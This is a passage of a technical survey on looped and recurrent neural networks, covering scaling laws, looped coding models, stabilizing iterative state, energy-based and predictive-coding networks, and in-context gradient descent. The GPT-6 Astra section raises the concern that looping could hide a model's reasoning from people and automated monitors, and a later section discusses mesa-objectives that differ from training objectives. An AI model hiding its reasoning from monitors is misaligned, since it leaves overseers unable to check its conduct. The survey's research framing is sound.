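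One of their 140-million-parameter models, trained at an average of eight iterations, had a loss of 3.28 after one iteration, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight. For illustration, a rough fit to these three rounded numbers gives L∞ = 2.95, Z = 0.84 and z = 0.93. The formula then gives these losses:

| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.28 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

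Each iteration removes about 60 percent of the remaining gap in loss, much as the averaging rule halves the remaining distance to its fixed point. The second iteration lowers the loss by 0.20, while iterations 9 through 16 together lower it by less than 0.001.

The floor differs from the loss at the average training depth by less than 0.2 percent on average. Training at a greater depth lowers the floor, but the loss approaches it more slowly because the speed depends on T divided by the average training depth. A model trained at 12 iterations needs about three times as many iterations as one trained at four to get equally close to its own floor. Prairie and colleagues also tried a formula with no floor, and its error was more than 40 times as large.

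### How much one iteration is worth

Prairie and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and tested how best to divide extra training compute between more iterations and more text. The ideal number of iterations grew as the 0.40 power of compute and the ideal amount of text as the 0.78 power, so with ten times the compute, it is best to use about 2.5 times the iterations and six times the text. With the most training compute they tried at 140 million parameters, a model that looped ten times averaged 16.2 on a collection of standard tests, while a model that didn't loop and trained on more text averaged 15.0. With the least compute, the model without a loop did slightly better.

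A developer with more compute could also build a larger model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made this comparison with 116 training runs. Every model performed 20 layers of computation. The ordinary models had 20 different layers, while the looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and a block that they ran two, four or eight times to supply the other 16. The more often the block ran, the fewer layers it contained and the fewer parameters the model had. One formula fit all the runs:

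L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the recurrent block, r is the number of iterations and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. The important one is φ, which would be 1 if running a block four times were as good as having four different blocks, and 0 if the extra three runs added nothing. Schwethelm and colleagues measured φ as 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

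Suppose that an ordinary 20-layer model has a billion parameters, or 50 million per layer. The looped version with four iterations has four layers that run once and four that repeat, for 200 million parameters of each kind. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, the model performs like an ordinary one with

200 + 1.89 × 200 ≈ 580 million parameters

The looped model stores about 410 million parameters, including a small matrix for input injection, but takes as much compute to train as the billion-parameter model. Looping makes the stored parameters more useful, but an ordinary model trained with the same compute would perform better.

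This disadvantage persisted in a pair of runs with about 20 times the compute of the biggest runs in the main set, but it depended on the design. Replacing the simple injection matrix with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the state between iterations and mix them, raised φ to 0.65. That would give the model in the example about 690 million effective parameters.

Truncated backpropagation, which sends gradients through only the last iterations, had the opposite effect. Huginn and Parcae both use it to save memory and computation. It cut training compute per token by about 30 percent, which allowed training on more text and lowered the loss at a given budget. But each iteration became less useful, and φ fell to 0.38, probably because the early iterations received a poorer training signal.

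These results concern average prediction error, and looping might still make better use of computation on reasoning tasks. An arithmetic experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests it does, since the looped network beat one that used the same computation and had four times as many layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences on math word problems or simple reasoning tests, but their models may have been too small to show any.

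### A coding model that works best with two iterations

In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter coding models on 18 trillion tokens of text and code to use one, two, three or four iterations. They tested each model only with the number of iterations it was trained to use, so overthinking can't explain the results. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs for a model to fix, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

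| Iterations | SWE-bench Verified (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Average of ten tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

LoopCoder-v2 improved a great deal with a second iteration, but a third made it worse than it was with one. Part of the reason may be an unusual shortcut. In most looped models, a token can't start its second iteration until it has finished its first. LoopCoder-v2 avoids this wait by starting each token's new iteration from the previous token's state, combined with the token's own original embedding. The model can then work on different iterations of neighboring tokens at the same time, but every extra iteration starts from another token's state instead of the token's own.

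Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at each iteration while the benefit of iterating shrinks, so the harm soon exceeds the benefit. They report that the harm is 30 to 45 times the benefit, but they measure the harm as a distance between states and the benefit as a change in predictions. These measures have no common unit, so the ratio doesn't show that the harm is greater. They also treat reversals in the direction of successive updates as a sign of wasted iterations, yet the sharpest reversal in their four-iteration model came at the second iteration, which they consider the most productive.

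Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they didn't train matching models without the shortcut. Ouro does not use the shortcut and improves on most tests up to its third or fourth iteration, so two iterations is probably not a general limit.

### Why the state drifts, and how to train it to settle

In May 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues looked for the cause of overthinking in a minimal example (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*). They trained a single transformer layer, repeated four times, to add four-digit numbers. With more repetitions, the model failed in one of two ways, depending on where it rescaled its state.

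In the first design, the layer rescales only the copy of the state that it uses for its calculations:

h → h + f(norm(h))

Each iteration adds an update to the old state, and nothing shrinks the total. The state keeps growing, like the number in the counting rule, until it is far from anything the decoder learned to read. In the second design, the layer rescales the state after adding the update:

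h → norm(h + f(h))

This state is bounded and usually settles, but often at a point that decodes to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell even sooner than in the first design.

Adding opening and closing layers made little difference. Training at random depths helped the first design keep its accuracy far beyond the training range, although the state still drifted. Penalizing the size of the change between iterations hardly helped, whereas a similar penalty on the last update had greatly improved the puzzle networks of Viakhirev and colleagues.

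Parcae prevents one source of drift by multiplying each number in the old state by a learned factor that always stays between 0 and 1, so the linear part of the update can't grow. Prairie and colleagues found that a looped model without this limit trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, while Parcae did so at all five. In the failed runs, the corresponding factor had reached 1 or more. Even with the limit, the state of Parcae's 1.3-billion-parameter model grew out of control after about 150,000 training steps, because the opening layers had begun to produce very large values. Rescaling those layers' output solved the problem.

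Yang, Han and colleagues instead train the whole block to settle. Their method pushes down the spectral radius of the block's Jacobian, J, because nearby states converge to a fixed point if that radius is below 1 there. Computing the radius exactly would take too long, so they estimate it by applying J to a random direction, which turns it toward the directions that J stretches most. They then measure how much J stretches the result, v, and train on

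(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · ‖Jv‖²

with λ = 0.1 and a random number of iterations. In the addition task, accuracy then stayed at 100 percent however long the network ran.

They also used the method to fine-tune Ouro 1.4B on 400,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
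|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the new method | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

The new method gave the best results at every depth and halved the drop in accuracy between four and eight iterations. But the model still did worse at eight iterations than at four, even though fine-tuning had sampled between 1 and 16.

If a network's iterations settle to a fixed point, stopping early can also save computation, and training from the fixed point alone can save memory, as Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad do with language models.

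A looped model normally stores separate attention data from every iteration for later tokens to use. In Ouro, this takes four times as much memory as a single pass. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro still solved 78.9 percent of GSM8K problems when it kept only the last iteration's data while writing its answer, but 18.7 percent when it kept only the first's. Jin and colleagues had likewise found that later tokens in Huginn benefit from the well-developed states of earlier ones. When Ouro shared data between iterations while processing the prompt, however, its accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

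### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, reports linked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a looped design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the narrower statement that the model's computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. A model that ran some of its layers two or three times could fit this limit, but so could an ordinary model with more layers, so the statement doesn't settle whether Astra loops. It does rule out anything like the thousands of iterations that maze solvers use.

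Safety researchers worry that looping hides reasoning from people and automated monitors, and Astra's shorter written reasoning could be a sign that some of its reasoning is now hidden. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning.

Results from open models give some support to that doubt. Huginn solved under 5 percent of GSM8K problems when it had to answer without writing out its working, however many iterations it ran. The two-iteration version of LoopCoder-v2 improved from 35 to 62 percent on LiveCodeBench after Yang, Guo and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning. In both cases, iterating added to written reasoning but did not replace it. But these models are much smaller than Astra, and a larger model may be able to do more within each pass.

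To show that Astra gains from extra iterations, researchers would have to test the same model at several depths, as Zhu and colleagues did for Ouro. A limit on depth and shorter written reasoning are not enough to show this.

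## Networks whose iterations minimize a known objective

Nobody can yet specify what Huginn or the Sudoku networks minimize as they iterate, if they minimize anything. They can be compared with two other kinds of network whose objectives are known. Researchers built the first kind to produce an answer by lowering a number it computes. The second kind is transformers that learned during training to fit a small model to the data in their input.

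Zucchet and Sacramento give a general description of such systems. An inner process adjusts some quantities φ to minimize an inner loss, and an outer loss measures how good the result is. The weights θ affect the result by changing the inner loss:

minimize L_out(φ*, θ) over θ, where φ* minimizes L_in(φ, θ)

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the outer loss corresponds to the base objective and the inner loss to the mesa-objective.

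### An energy for every answer

An ordinary solver takes a problem x and outputs an answer y. An energy-based network takes both and outputs a single number, E(x, y), which should be low when y is a good answer to x. To solve a problem, a program starts with a random y and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

y_{k+1} = y_k − λ∇_y E(x, y_k)

Here λ is the step size. The weights stay fixed, and only the answer changes.

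Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, trained networks to find answers by minimizing an energy. In training, they ran the network for five steps from random noise or an answer saved from an earlier run, then adjusted its weights to bring the result closer to the correct answer. Starting from saved answers let the network train on states that take more than five steps to reach, so it was less likely to get worse when it ran longer. At test time, it stopped when the energy stopped changing.

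They argue for this design on the grounds that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For a logical formula, the energy could be the number of clauses that an assignment violates. This is quick to compute, whereas finding an assignment that violates none may take exponentially long. A small network could therefore represent the checker even if it couldn't represent a solver. Finding the minimum can still take exponentially long, and gradient descent can get stuck before reaching it.

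One task was to compute the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes in a graph. After training on graphs of up to 10 nodes, the energy network had a mean squared error of 0.046 on graphs of 15 nodes, compared with 0.108 for a recurrent network. With more steps, it also worked on graphs of 30 nodes, while the recurrent network did not. The recurrent network was a weak baseline, since it couldn't learn to copy numbers from its input to its output. On harder matrix inversions, the two networks had nearly equal errors, at 0.208 and 0.212. The energy network also had difficulty when answers had to be discrete, as in Sudoku.

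Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, largely overcame that problem. Their network learns ten energy functions for each problem, from very smooth to sharp, and descends them in order. Training adds known noise to a correct answer and trains the network to match the energy's gradient to that noise, so a step downhill removes it. Training therefore no longer runs the descent. A second training term pushes the energy of a corrupted answer above that of the correct one. At test time, the program accepts a step only if it lowers the energy.

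The training set had Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, and the test set had harder ones with 17 to 34. The table shows the percentage solved as each part of the method was added. The first version uses the noisy updates of a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise.

| Version | Similar puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy diffusion updates | 97.0 | 35.0 |
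| One gradient step per energy function | 98.8 | 45.1 |
| Several steps per energy function | 99.3 | 59.7 |
| Several steps, trained with corrupted answers | 99.4 | 62.1 |

Taking several steps instead of one added half a point on similar puzzles and almost 15 points on harder ones. The benefit was much smaller for matrix inversion, where going from 10 steps to 40 lowered the error on harder problems by 2 percent.

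Du and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures on Sudoku occurred because the network assigned a partly wrong grid a lower energy than the correct one. More steps can't fix these failures, because the network is successfully minimizing an energy that favors the wrong grid. This is a small, harmless case of a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective, and the researchers could see it because they could read the energy of both grids.

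### Energy-Based Transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text, video and images. For text, the network outputs an energy, which measures how well a candidate set of next-token probabilities fits the words so far. Prediction starts from a random candidate and improves it by gradient descent on the energy. Training compares the final candidate with the actual next token and backpropagates the error through every step, which requires second derivatives. Adding noise and varying the size and number of steps helped the network learn an energy that is also usable for candidates off the most direct path to the answer.

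The network can spend extra computation on a token by taking more steps, or by refining several random candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy. Together, these methods lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 29 percent. The gains were largest on text that differed most from the training data.

The two methods interact. On a bracket-matching test, more steps alone lowered perplexity by 7 percent, and more steps combined with choosing among candidates lowered it by 19 percent. When the model was trained without noise, more steps alone lowered perplexity by 17 percent and choosing added nothing, perhaps because the candidates ended up nearly the same. Training with a fixed step size removed nearly all of the benefit.

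Equilibrium Reasoners also choose among several runs, but they pick the one with the smallest residual, which measures only whether the state has settled. An energy function scores the answer itself, although the score can be wrong.

The evidence so far comes from models of at most 800 million parameters. In one comparison, the energy-based model had slightly higher perplexity than an ordinary transformer on its training text (33.4 against 31.4) but lower perplexity on three of four other tests, including GSM8K (43.3 against 49.6). The GSM8K figures measure how well the models predict the text of math problems, and the models were too small to solve many of those problems. Gladstone and colleagues expect their design to overtake ordinary transformers at much larger scales, but this is an extrapolation. Each step also requires extra computation, and badly chosen step sizes make training unstable.

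Other researchers have derived transformer layers from an energy function. In *NRGPT* (2025), the network's updates move the tokens' states across an energy landscape, and the model performed well on Shakespeare, nested list operations and web text. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) tests energy-derived layers at about 100 million parameters.

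### Predictive coding on Sudoku

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, described a Sudoku network that minimizes a different kind of energy. Predictive coding is a brain-inspired method in which each group of units predicts the activity of the next. Here four groups form a ring, and one of them also receives the puzzle. If x_i is the activity of group i and x̂_i is the prediction of it, the energy is

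E = ½ Σ_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²

A sweep is one round of gradient descent updates on the energy. The energy reaches zero when every group matches its prediction, and the state is then a fixed point of the equilibrium model built from the same layers. Salvatori and Forasassi prove that if every layer is a contraction, the descent can stop only at such a fixed point.

Training the network involves letting it settle, nudging its output slightly toward the correct answer and letting it settle again. The difference between the two settled states determines how the weights change.

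They rated each puzzle by its chain depth, the number of rounds a simple solver needs if it fills in every forced cell in each round. When no cell is forced, the solver looks up one correct digit. The number of sweeps the network needed to reach a lasting correct answer rose with chain depth (rank correlation 0.85). We would expect this if each deduction has to wait for earlier ones. Accuracy on hard puzzles was still improving after 500 sweeps.

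A second version settles in up to 32 rounds, feeding its previous answer back in each time. It has a tenth as many parameters but solved 85.7 percent of puzzles on a single attempt, versus 68.2 percent for the first version. It solved 80 percent of puzzles in the first round, and the number of rounds it needed correlated only 0.32 with chain depth. Each round is a complete settling process, so the round count probably misses many of the steps. When both versions attempted 1,024 relabeled copies of each puzzle and kept the most confident answer, their scores rose to 99.3 and 97.2 percent.

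The energy measures the mismatch between the network's activity and its own predictions. It contains no Sudoku rules, and it is zero whether the network settles on a correct grid or a wrong one. The network clearly minimizes this energy, but anything it has learned about Sudoku is in the layers that make the predictions. Knowing the energy therefore helps less in predicting the network's answers than it would if the energy scored the answers themselves.

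### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The energy-based networks follow a gradient because a programmer wrote that instruction into them. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that ordinary training can produce the same procedure. They were trying to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

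Suppose the input contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y when x = 3. One way to answer is to fit the rule y = wx by minimizing the squared error:

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)² = 2.5(w − 2)²

The slope is 5(w − 2), so with a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent changes w to

w − 0.5(w − 2) = (w + 2)/2

This is the averaging rule with c = 2, and it halves the distance to the correct weight each time.

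| Step | Weight w | Error left on (1, 2) | Error left on (2, 4) | Loss | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 5.25 |

An attention layer can take these steps without storing w. Attention updates each token by adding up information from other tokens, weighted by how well they match. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax function. With suitable weights, the match between two tokens is the product of their x values, and the information passed on is the example's remaining error times the step size. For the query at x = 3, the first layer adds

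0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

which is the prediction at w = 1. The same layer subtracts 1 and 2 from the examples' y values, leaving the errors in the second row of the table. A second copy of the layer works on those errors and adds 1.5 to the prediction. Looping the layer therefore performs more steps of gradient descent. The layer never computes the loss itself, only the errors that determine its slope.

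### What trained transformers do

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make a linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. To see whether training produces a similar layer, they trained a single one on random linear problems. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient descent step. After a correction for scale, its weights were also close enough to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, with smaller steps, the error fell just as it did under repeated gradient descent.

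A looped version trained to apply one layer twice did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. It matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to the way language models train. Their transformers predicted the next observation in a sequence. In the simplest case, each observation s was a matrix times the previous one, plus noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network had to infer it from the observations so far. The proposed mesa-objective at time t is

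L_t(Φ) = Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} ½‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖²

where Φ is the network's running estimate of the matrix.

To minimize this loss, the network first has to pair each observation with the one before it. Training seems to produce this pairing, since linear probes recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. When networks with one linear attention layer were given the pairs as input, their learned weights implemented a gradient step almost exactly.

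The evidence is less direct for deeper networks. In a six-layer linear network, replacing 3,200 parameters per attention head with 16 barely hurt performance, but the researchers found the resulting formula hard to interpret. They therefore used probes, which predicted the next observation more accurately in later layers and with more context. Other probes found the transformed inputs that a faster version of the algorithm would need. Standard seven-layer transformers showed the same patterns. Their error fell with context almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the constructed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well, not to imitate the transformer.

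These results fit gradual optimization but could also fit other methods. Any network that improves its prediction from layer to layer will make the next observation easier to decode in later layers, and two good algorithms can have similar errors. A stronger test would be to change the estimate of Φ inside the network and see whether its predictions change accordingly, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's plan.

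Researchers also disagree about which algorithm the network uses. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. In the example above, dividing the slope by the curvature, 5, takes w from 0 to 2 in one step. Both methods minimize the same squared error, so the disagreement is more about how the network optimizes than whether it does.

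### Looped transformers on the same problems

Most of these transformers had separate weights for each layer. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer looped transformer on linear problems with 20 variables and 40 examples. It matched a standard 12-layer transformer with 12 times as many parameters and came close to the exact least-squares solution. A network trained with 30 iterations converged and stayed accurate when it ran longer. Networks trained without input injection or with too few iterations diverged when they ran for more iterations than in training.

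The looped networks usually settled before reaching their training depth, so further iterations preserved the answer without improving it. Yang and colleagues trained them to reach the answer within that depth, so training didn't reward improvement beyond it. Reaching the least-squares answer doesn't show that a network used gradient descent.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved a stronger result for a simpler network. For a looped layer of linear attention trained on linear problems with Gaussian data, the weights that minimize training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent per iteration. Preconditioning rescales the gradient to suit the typical steepness in each direction. Under further assumptions, they also proved that training gets close to these weights.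 An earlier paper, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), had proved the result about the best weights for a single layer.

The proof requires most entries of the weight matrices to be zero from the start, and its guarantee on the final error is no better than a single step could achieve. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) improved the analysis and proved that two or more iterations do strictly better than one. This is the clearest case in which ordinary training makes a looped network optimize a known objective, though only for linear problems.

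### From toy data to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can also fit curves, such as sine waves. Its other layers first transform the inputs, and it then fits a linear model to the result. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to standard softmax attention and to classification.

Without retraining, the sequence-trained transformers could also solve regression problems from examples in their input. Their error rose briefly before it fell, as it sometimes does in language models. Von Oswald and colleagues traced this rise to the pairing step. In a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the network correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but also treats x₂ as the target for y₁. These false pairs add the most error early in the list.

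A quirk in common is weak evidence that two systems work the same way. Language consists of discrete words with a deep hierarchical structure, and no single squared-error loss obviously describes the task in a prompt. In 2023, Dai, Sun and colleagues argued that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent when they learn from a prompt. Other researchers have questioned whether pretrained transformers do this, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reexamines the comparison. The evidence for large language models is much weaker than the match between weights and algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues found in a single linear layer.

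## Why puzzle solvers extrapolate and language models level off

Some maze solvers trained with 30 iterations can use thousands, while Huginn, trained with an average of 33, gains little after 16. The difference comes partly from the problems. A larger maze requires a longer series of steps, each dependent on the one before, and a network that runs too few iterations can't finish them.

### How far information travels in one iteration

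A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters updates each pixel from that pixel and its eight neighbors, so information moves at most one pixel per layer. The maze solver of Bansal and colleagues applies five layers per iteration. If they all have 3×3 filters, information moves at most five pixels per iteration, and covering a distance of L pixels takes at least L/5 iterations. (The encoder and decoder add a few pixels, which this estimate ignores.)

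Each maze square is two pixels wide in the images. Opposite corners of a 9×9 maze are eight squares apart, or 16 pixels, so information needs at least four iterations to cross. This minimum holds for any method, because a convolution passes information through walls as easily as along corridors. A network that follows the corridors, as dead-end filling does, may need many more. The longest path that fits in a 9×9 maze is 48 squares, or 96 pixels, which takes 20 iterations.

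| Maze | Between opposite corners (pixels) | Minimum iterations | Longest possible path (pixels) | Iterations to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 20 |
| 13×13 | 24 | 5 | 192 | 39 |
| 201×201 | 400 | 80 | 40,800 | 8,160 |

At its training depth of 30 iterations, a network can carry information only about 150 pixels, so it can't reliably solve a 201×201 maze whose start and goal are in opposite corners, whatever method it has learned. Bansal and colleagues used 2,000 iterations, which is enough to follow 10,000 pixels of corridor.

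Networks with recall and progress training took an average of 22 iterations to solve 13×13 mazes, over four times the minimum, which suggests that they follow corridors.

Computing prefix sums has a stricter limit, because information can travel only along the string. The last of 512 output bits depends on the first input bit, 511 positions away, so the network needs about 102 iterations. Its accuracy peaked at about 240 iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw the correct output of their earlier networks appear at the start of the string and spread toward the end, much as it would for a person adding the bits in order. Networks they trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations could solve 16-bit strings in four iterations.

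Feed-forward networks with the same reach did much worse on long strings, so enough reach does not guarantee extrapolation. The recurrent networks had also learned a step they could keep repeating.

In chess, information can cross the 8×8 board in two iterations, so distance doesn't explain why these networks benefit from 30. A harder puzzle may require more steps of reasoning, but the network's iterations may not correspond to those steps. This could be why accuracy on chess levels off even though the network's design and training are nearly the same as for mazes.

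### Covering more ground by doubling

In a single transformer layer, a token can draw on any earlier token, so distance matters much less than the number of steps that depend on one another, and even that number can sometimes be greatly reduced. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a looped transformer can test whether two points in a graph are connected in a number of iterations that grows only logarithmically with the number of points. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for graphs of every size.

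Their construction works by doubling. Let B_ℓ(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^ℓ steps leads from point i to point j:

1. B_0(i, j) is true if i and j are the same point or an edge leads from i to j.
2. B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if there is some point k for which B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true.

Each iteration applies the second rule to all pairs of points at once, which doubles the maximum path length covered, from one step to two, four and eight. A 201×201 maze is built on a grid of 10,201 points, and 14 iterations of a two-layer block would be enough to test whether any two of them are connected. But the construction saves time by working in parallel, which requires n³ blank tokens as working space, or about a trillion for this maze.

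Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize in one pass. Their network repeats an eight-layer block about log₂ n times for a string of length n. With fixed depth, the network's width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n. Under another standard conjecture, logarithmic depth is still not enough for some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

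Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that such a network can need very few weights. They prove that one layer, looped about log₂ n times, can combine n elements of any finite group, such as n successive shuffles of a deck of cards. They also prove that one looped layer can simulate any L-layer transformer that has only R distinct layers. The looped layer must be wide enough to hold all R side by side, so this saves weights only if the original transformer repeats layers.

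In experiments, looping a small block nearly matched a much deeper network. When asked to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps, a network with 12 different layers was right 100 percent of the time, and a single layer looped 12 times was right 99.6 percent. A single layer run once always failed.

### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a series of rearrangements of five objects. Adding about five layers doubled the length of the series a network could track, while doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. Training can therefore find solutions that use depth efficiently. But these networks had separate weights for each layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a looped network trained on short series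 could handle longer ones by iterating more.

In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation with small looped transformers. In one task, the network had to decide whether a path led from one point in a graph to another. Each point could attend only to its neighbors, so a path of N steps needed N iterations. After training on paths of one to five steps with five to eight iterations, the network solved paths of up to eight steps perfectly if it ran for enough iterations. With one iteration too few, its accuracy fell to chance.

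On 10-step paths, the network stayed at chance no matter how many iterations it ran. Doubling the size of its state raised accuracy on these paths to 84 percent, so the number of iterations was evidently not the only limit. No version solved 12-step paths.

The training signal also affected what the network learned. When Chen trained networks on the error after every iteration, with a small weight, instead of on the final error alone, accuracy on ten-step paths fell from 84 percent to chance. After one iteration, these networks were right about 69 percent of the time on 12-step paths, although no information could have traveled that far. Chen suggests that they had learned shortcuts, such as guessing from the number of edges. Training on intermediate answers can also help. The Sudoku networks of Huang and colleagues improved greatly with a loss and a weight update after every segment, perhaps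 because each segment contains 42 layers of computation, enough to make real progress toward a solution.

Learned halting did not extrapolate either. A network with a learned stopping rule ran about 3 iterations for one-step paths but only about 4.5 for paths of 8 to 12 steps.

Extra iterations also can't correct a method that is wrong for the problem, as Knutson and colleagues found on mazes with loops.

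### The cases compared

In this table, the greatest useful test depth is roughly the depth beyond which researchers saw no clear gains, or the greatest depth they tried if accuracy was still rising.

| Network and task | Training depth | Greatest useful test depth | What makes problems harder | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net, mazes | Up to 30 | 2,000 on 201×201 mazes, 20,000 on one 801×801 maze | Size | State usually alternates between two points, answer stays the same |
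| Bansal and colleagues, bit strings | Up to 30 | About 240 on 512 bits | Length | State appears to settle |
| Bansal and colleagues, chess | Up to 30 | About 60 | Ratings set by human players | Accuracy stays at a ceiling |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, Sudoku | 16 segments | 1,024 segments | Amount of backtracking | State often settles, on a right or wrong grid |
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | 3 per move | About 18 extra before the first move | Length and order of box pushes | Slight decline after about 48 extra |
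| Chen, paths in graphs | 5 to 8 | 8, or 10 with a larger state | Steps in the path | Answer stays the same up to 20 |
| Chen, family relations in text | 1 to 12 | About 12 | Links in the chain | Accuracy stays level up to 20 |
| Huginn, language | Average of 33 | 16 to 32 | No single measure | Nearly all tokens settle |
| Ouro, language | 4 | 3 to 5 | No single measure | Accuracy falls |
| Parcae, language | Averages of 2 to 12 | About the average training depth | No single measure | Loss approaches a floor |

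### Why language models level off

One explanation is that text has no single scale of difficulty. A larger maze reliably needs more steps, whereas a question can be hard because it is ambiguous, uses a rare word or requires a long deduction. Only the long deduction clearly calls for more iterations, and a test score averages over all three kinds of difficulty. Even for puzzles, researchers sometimes have to choose a scale. Labovich measured the difficulty of a Sudoku by how often a solver had to backtrack, with 38 backtracks as the dividing line between easy and hard.

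Chen's text task avoids this complication. The network reads shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", some of them irrelevant, and decides whether a claimed relation between two people is correct. Difficulty depends on the number of links between them. On chains of five links, the longest in training, accuracy rose from 69.8 percent at one iteration to 81.7 percent at 12, but was no higher at 20. On chains of nine links, accuracy was close to chance. The lack of a clear difficulty scale therefore can't fully explain why language models level off.

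Missing knowledge can't explain this result either, because the sentences contain every fact the network needs. Chen argues that each link gives the network another chance to follow the wrong person, and that later iterations don't reliably correct the mistake. This is plausible, but Chen inferred it from overall accuracy and did not trace individual mistakes.

A second explanation is that predicting one token of ordinary text rarely takes much depth. Many tokens are easy to predict, and a model that writes out its working divides a long calculation into short ones, each with its own set of iterations. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment supports this explanation, because when networks had to answer without writing out any working, looping helped far more on long expressions than on short ones.

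Lack of knowledge is a third explanation, since iterating can't recover a fact the model never learned. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text and compared four layers run once, the same four looped six times, and 24 different layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The reasoning exercises include following chains of variable assignments.

| Type of question | 4 layers | 4 layers, looped 6 times | 24 layers |
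|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Math word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning exercises | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Looping closed about half of the gap between the small and large models on facts and three-quarters on math problems, and the looped model beat the large one on the reasoning exercises. Scores on all four types of question kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of depth, as Saunshi and colleagues increased the number of loops to 12. But they trained a new model for each number of loops, so their results show the benefit of training at greater depth, not of running a finished model for longer.

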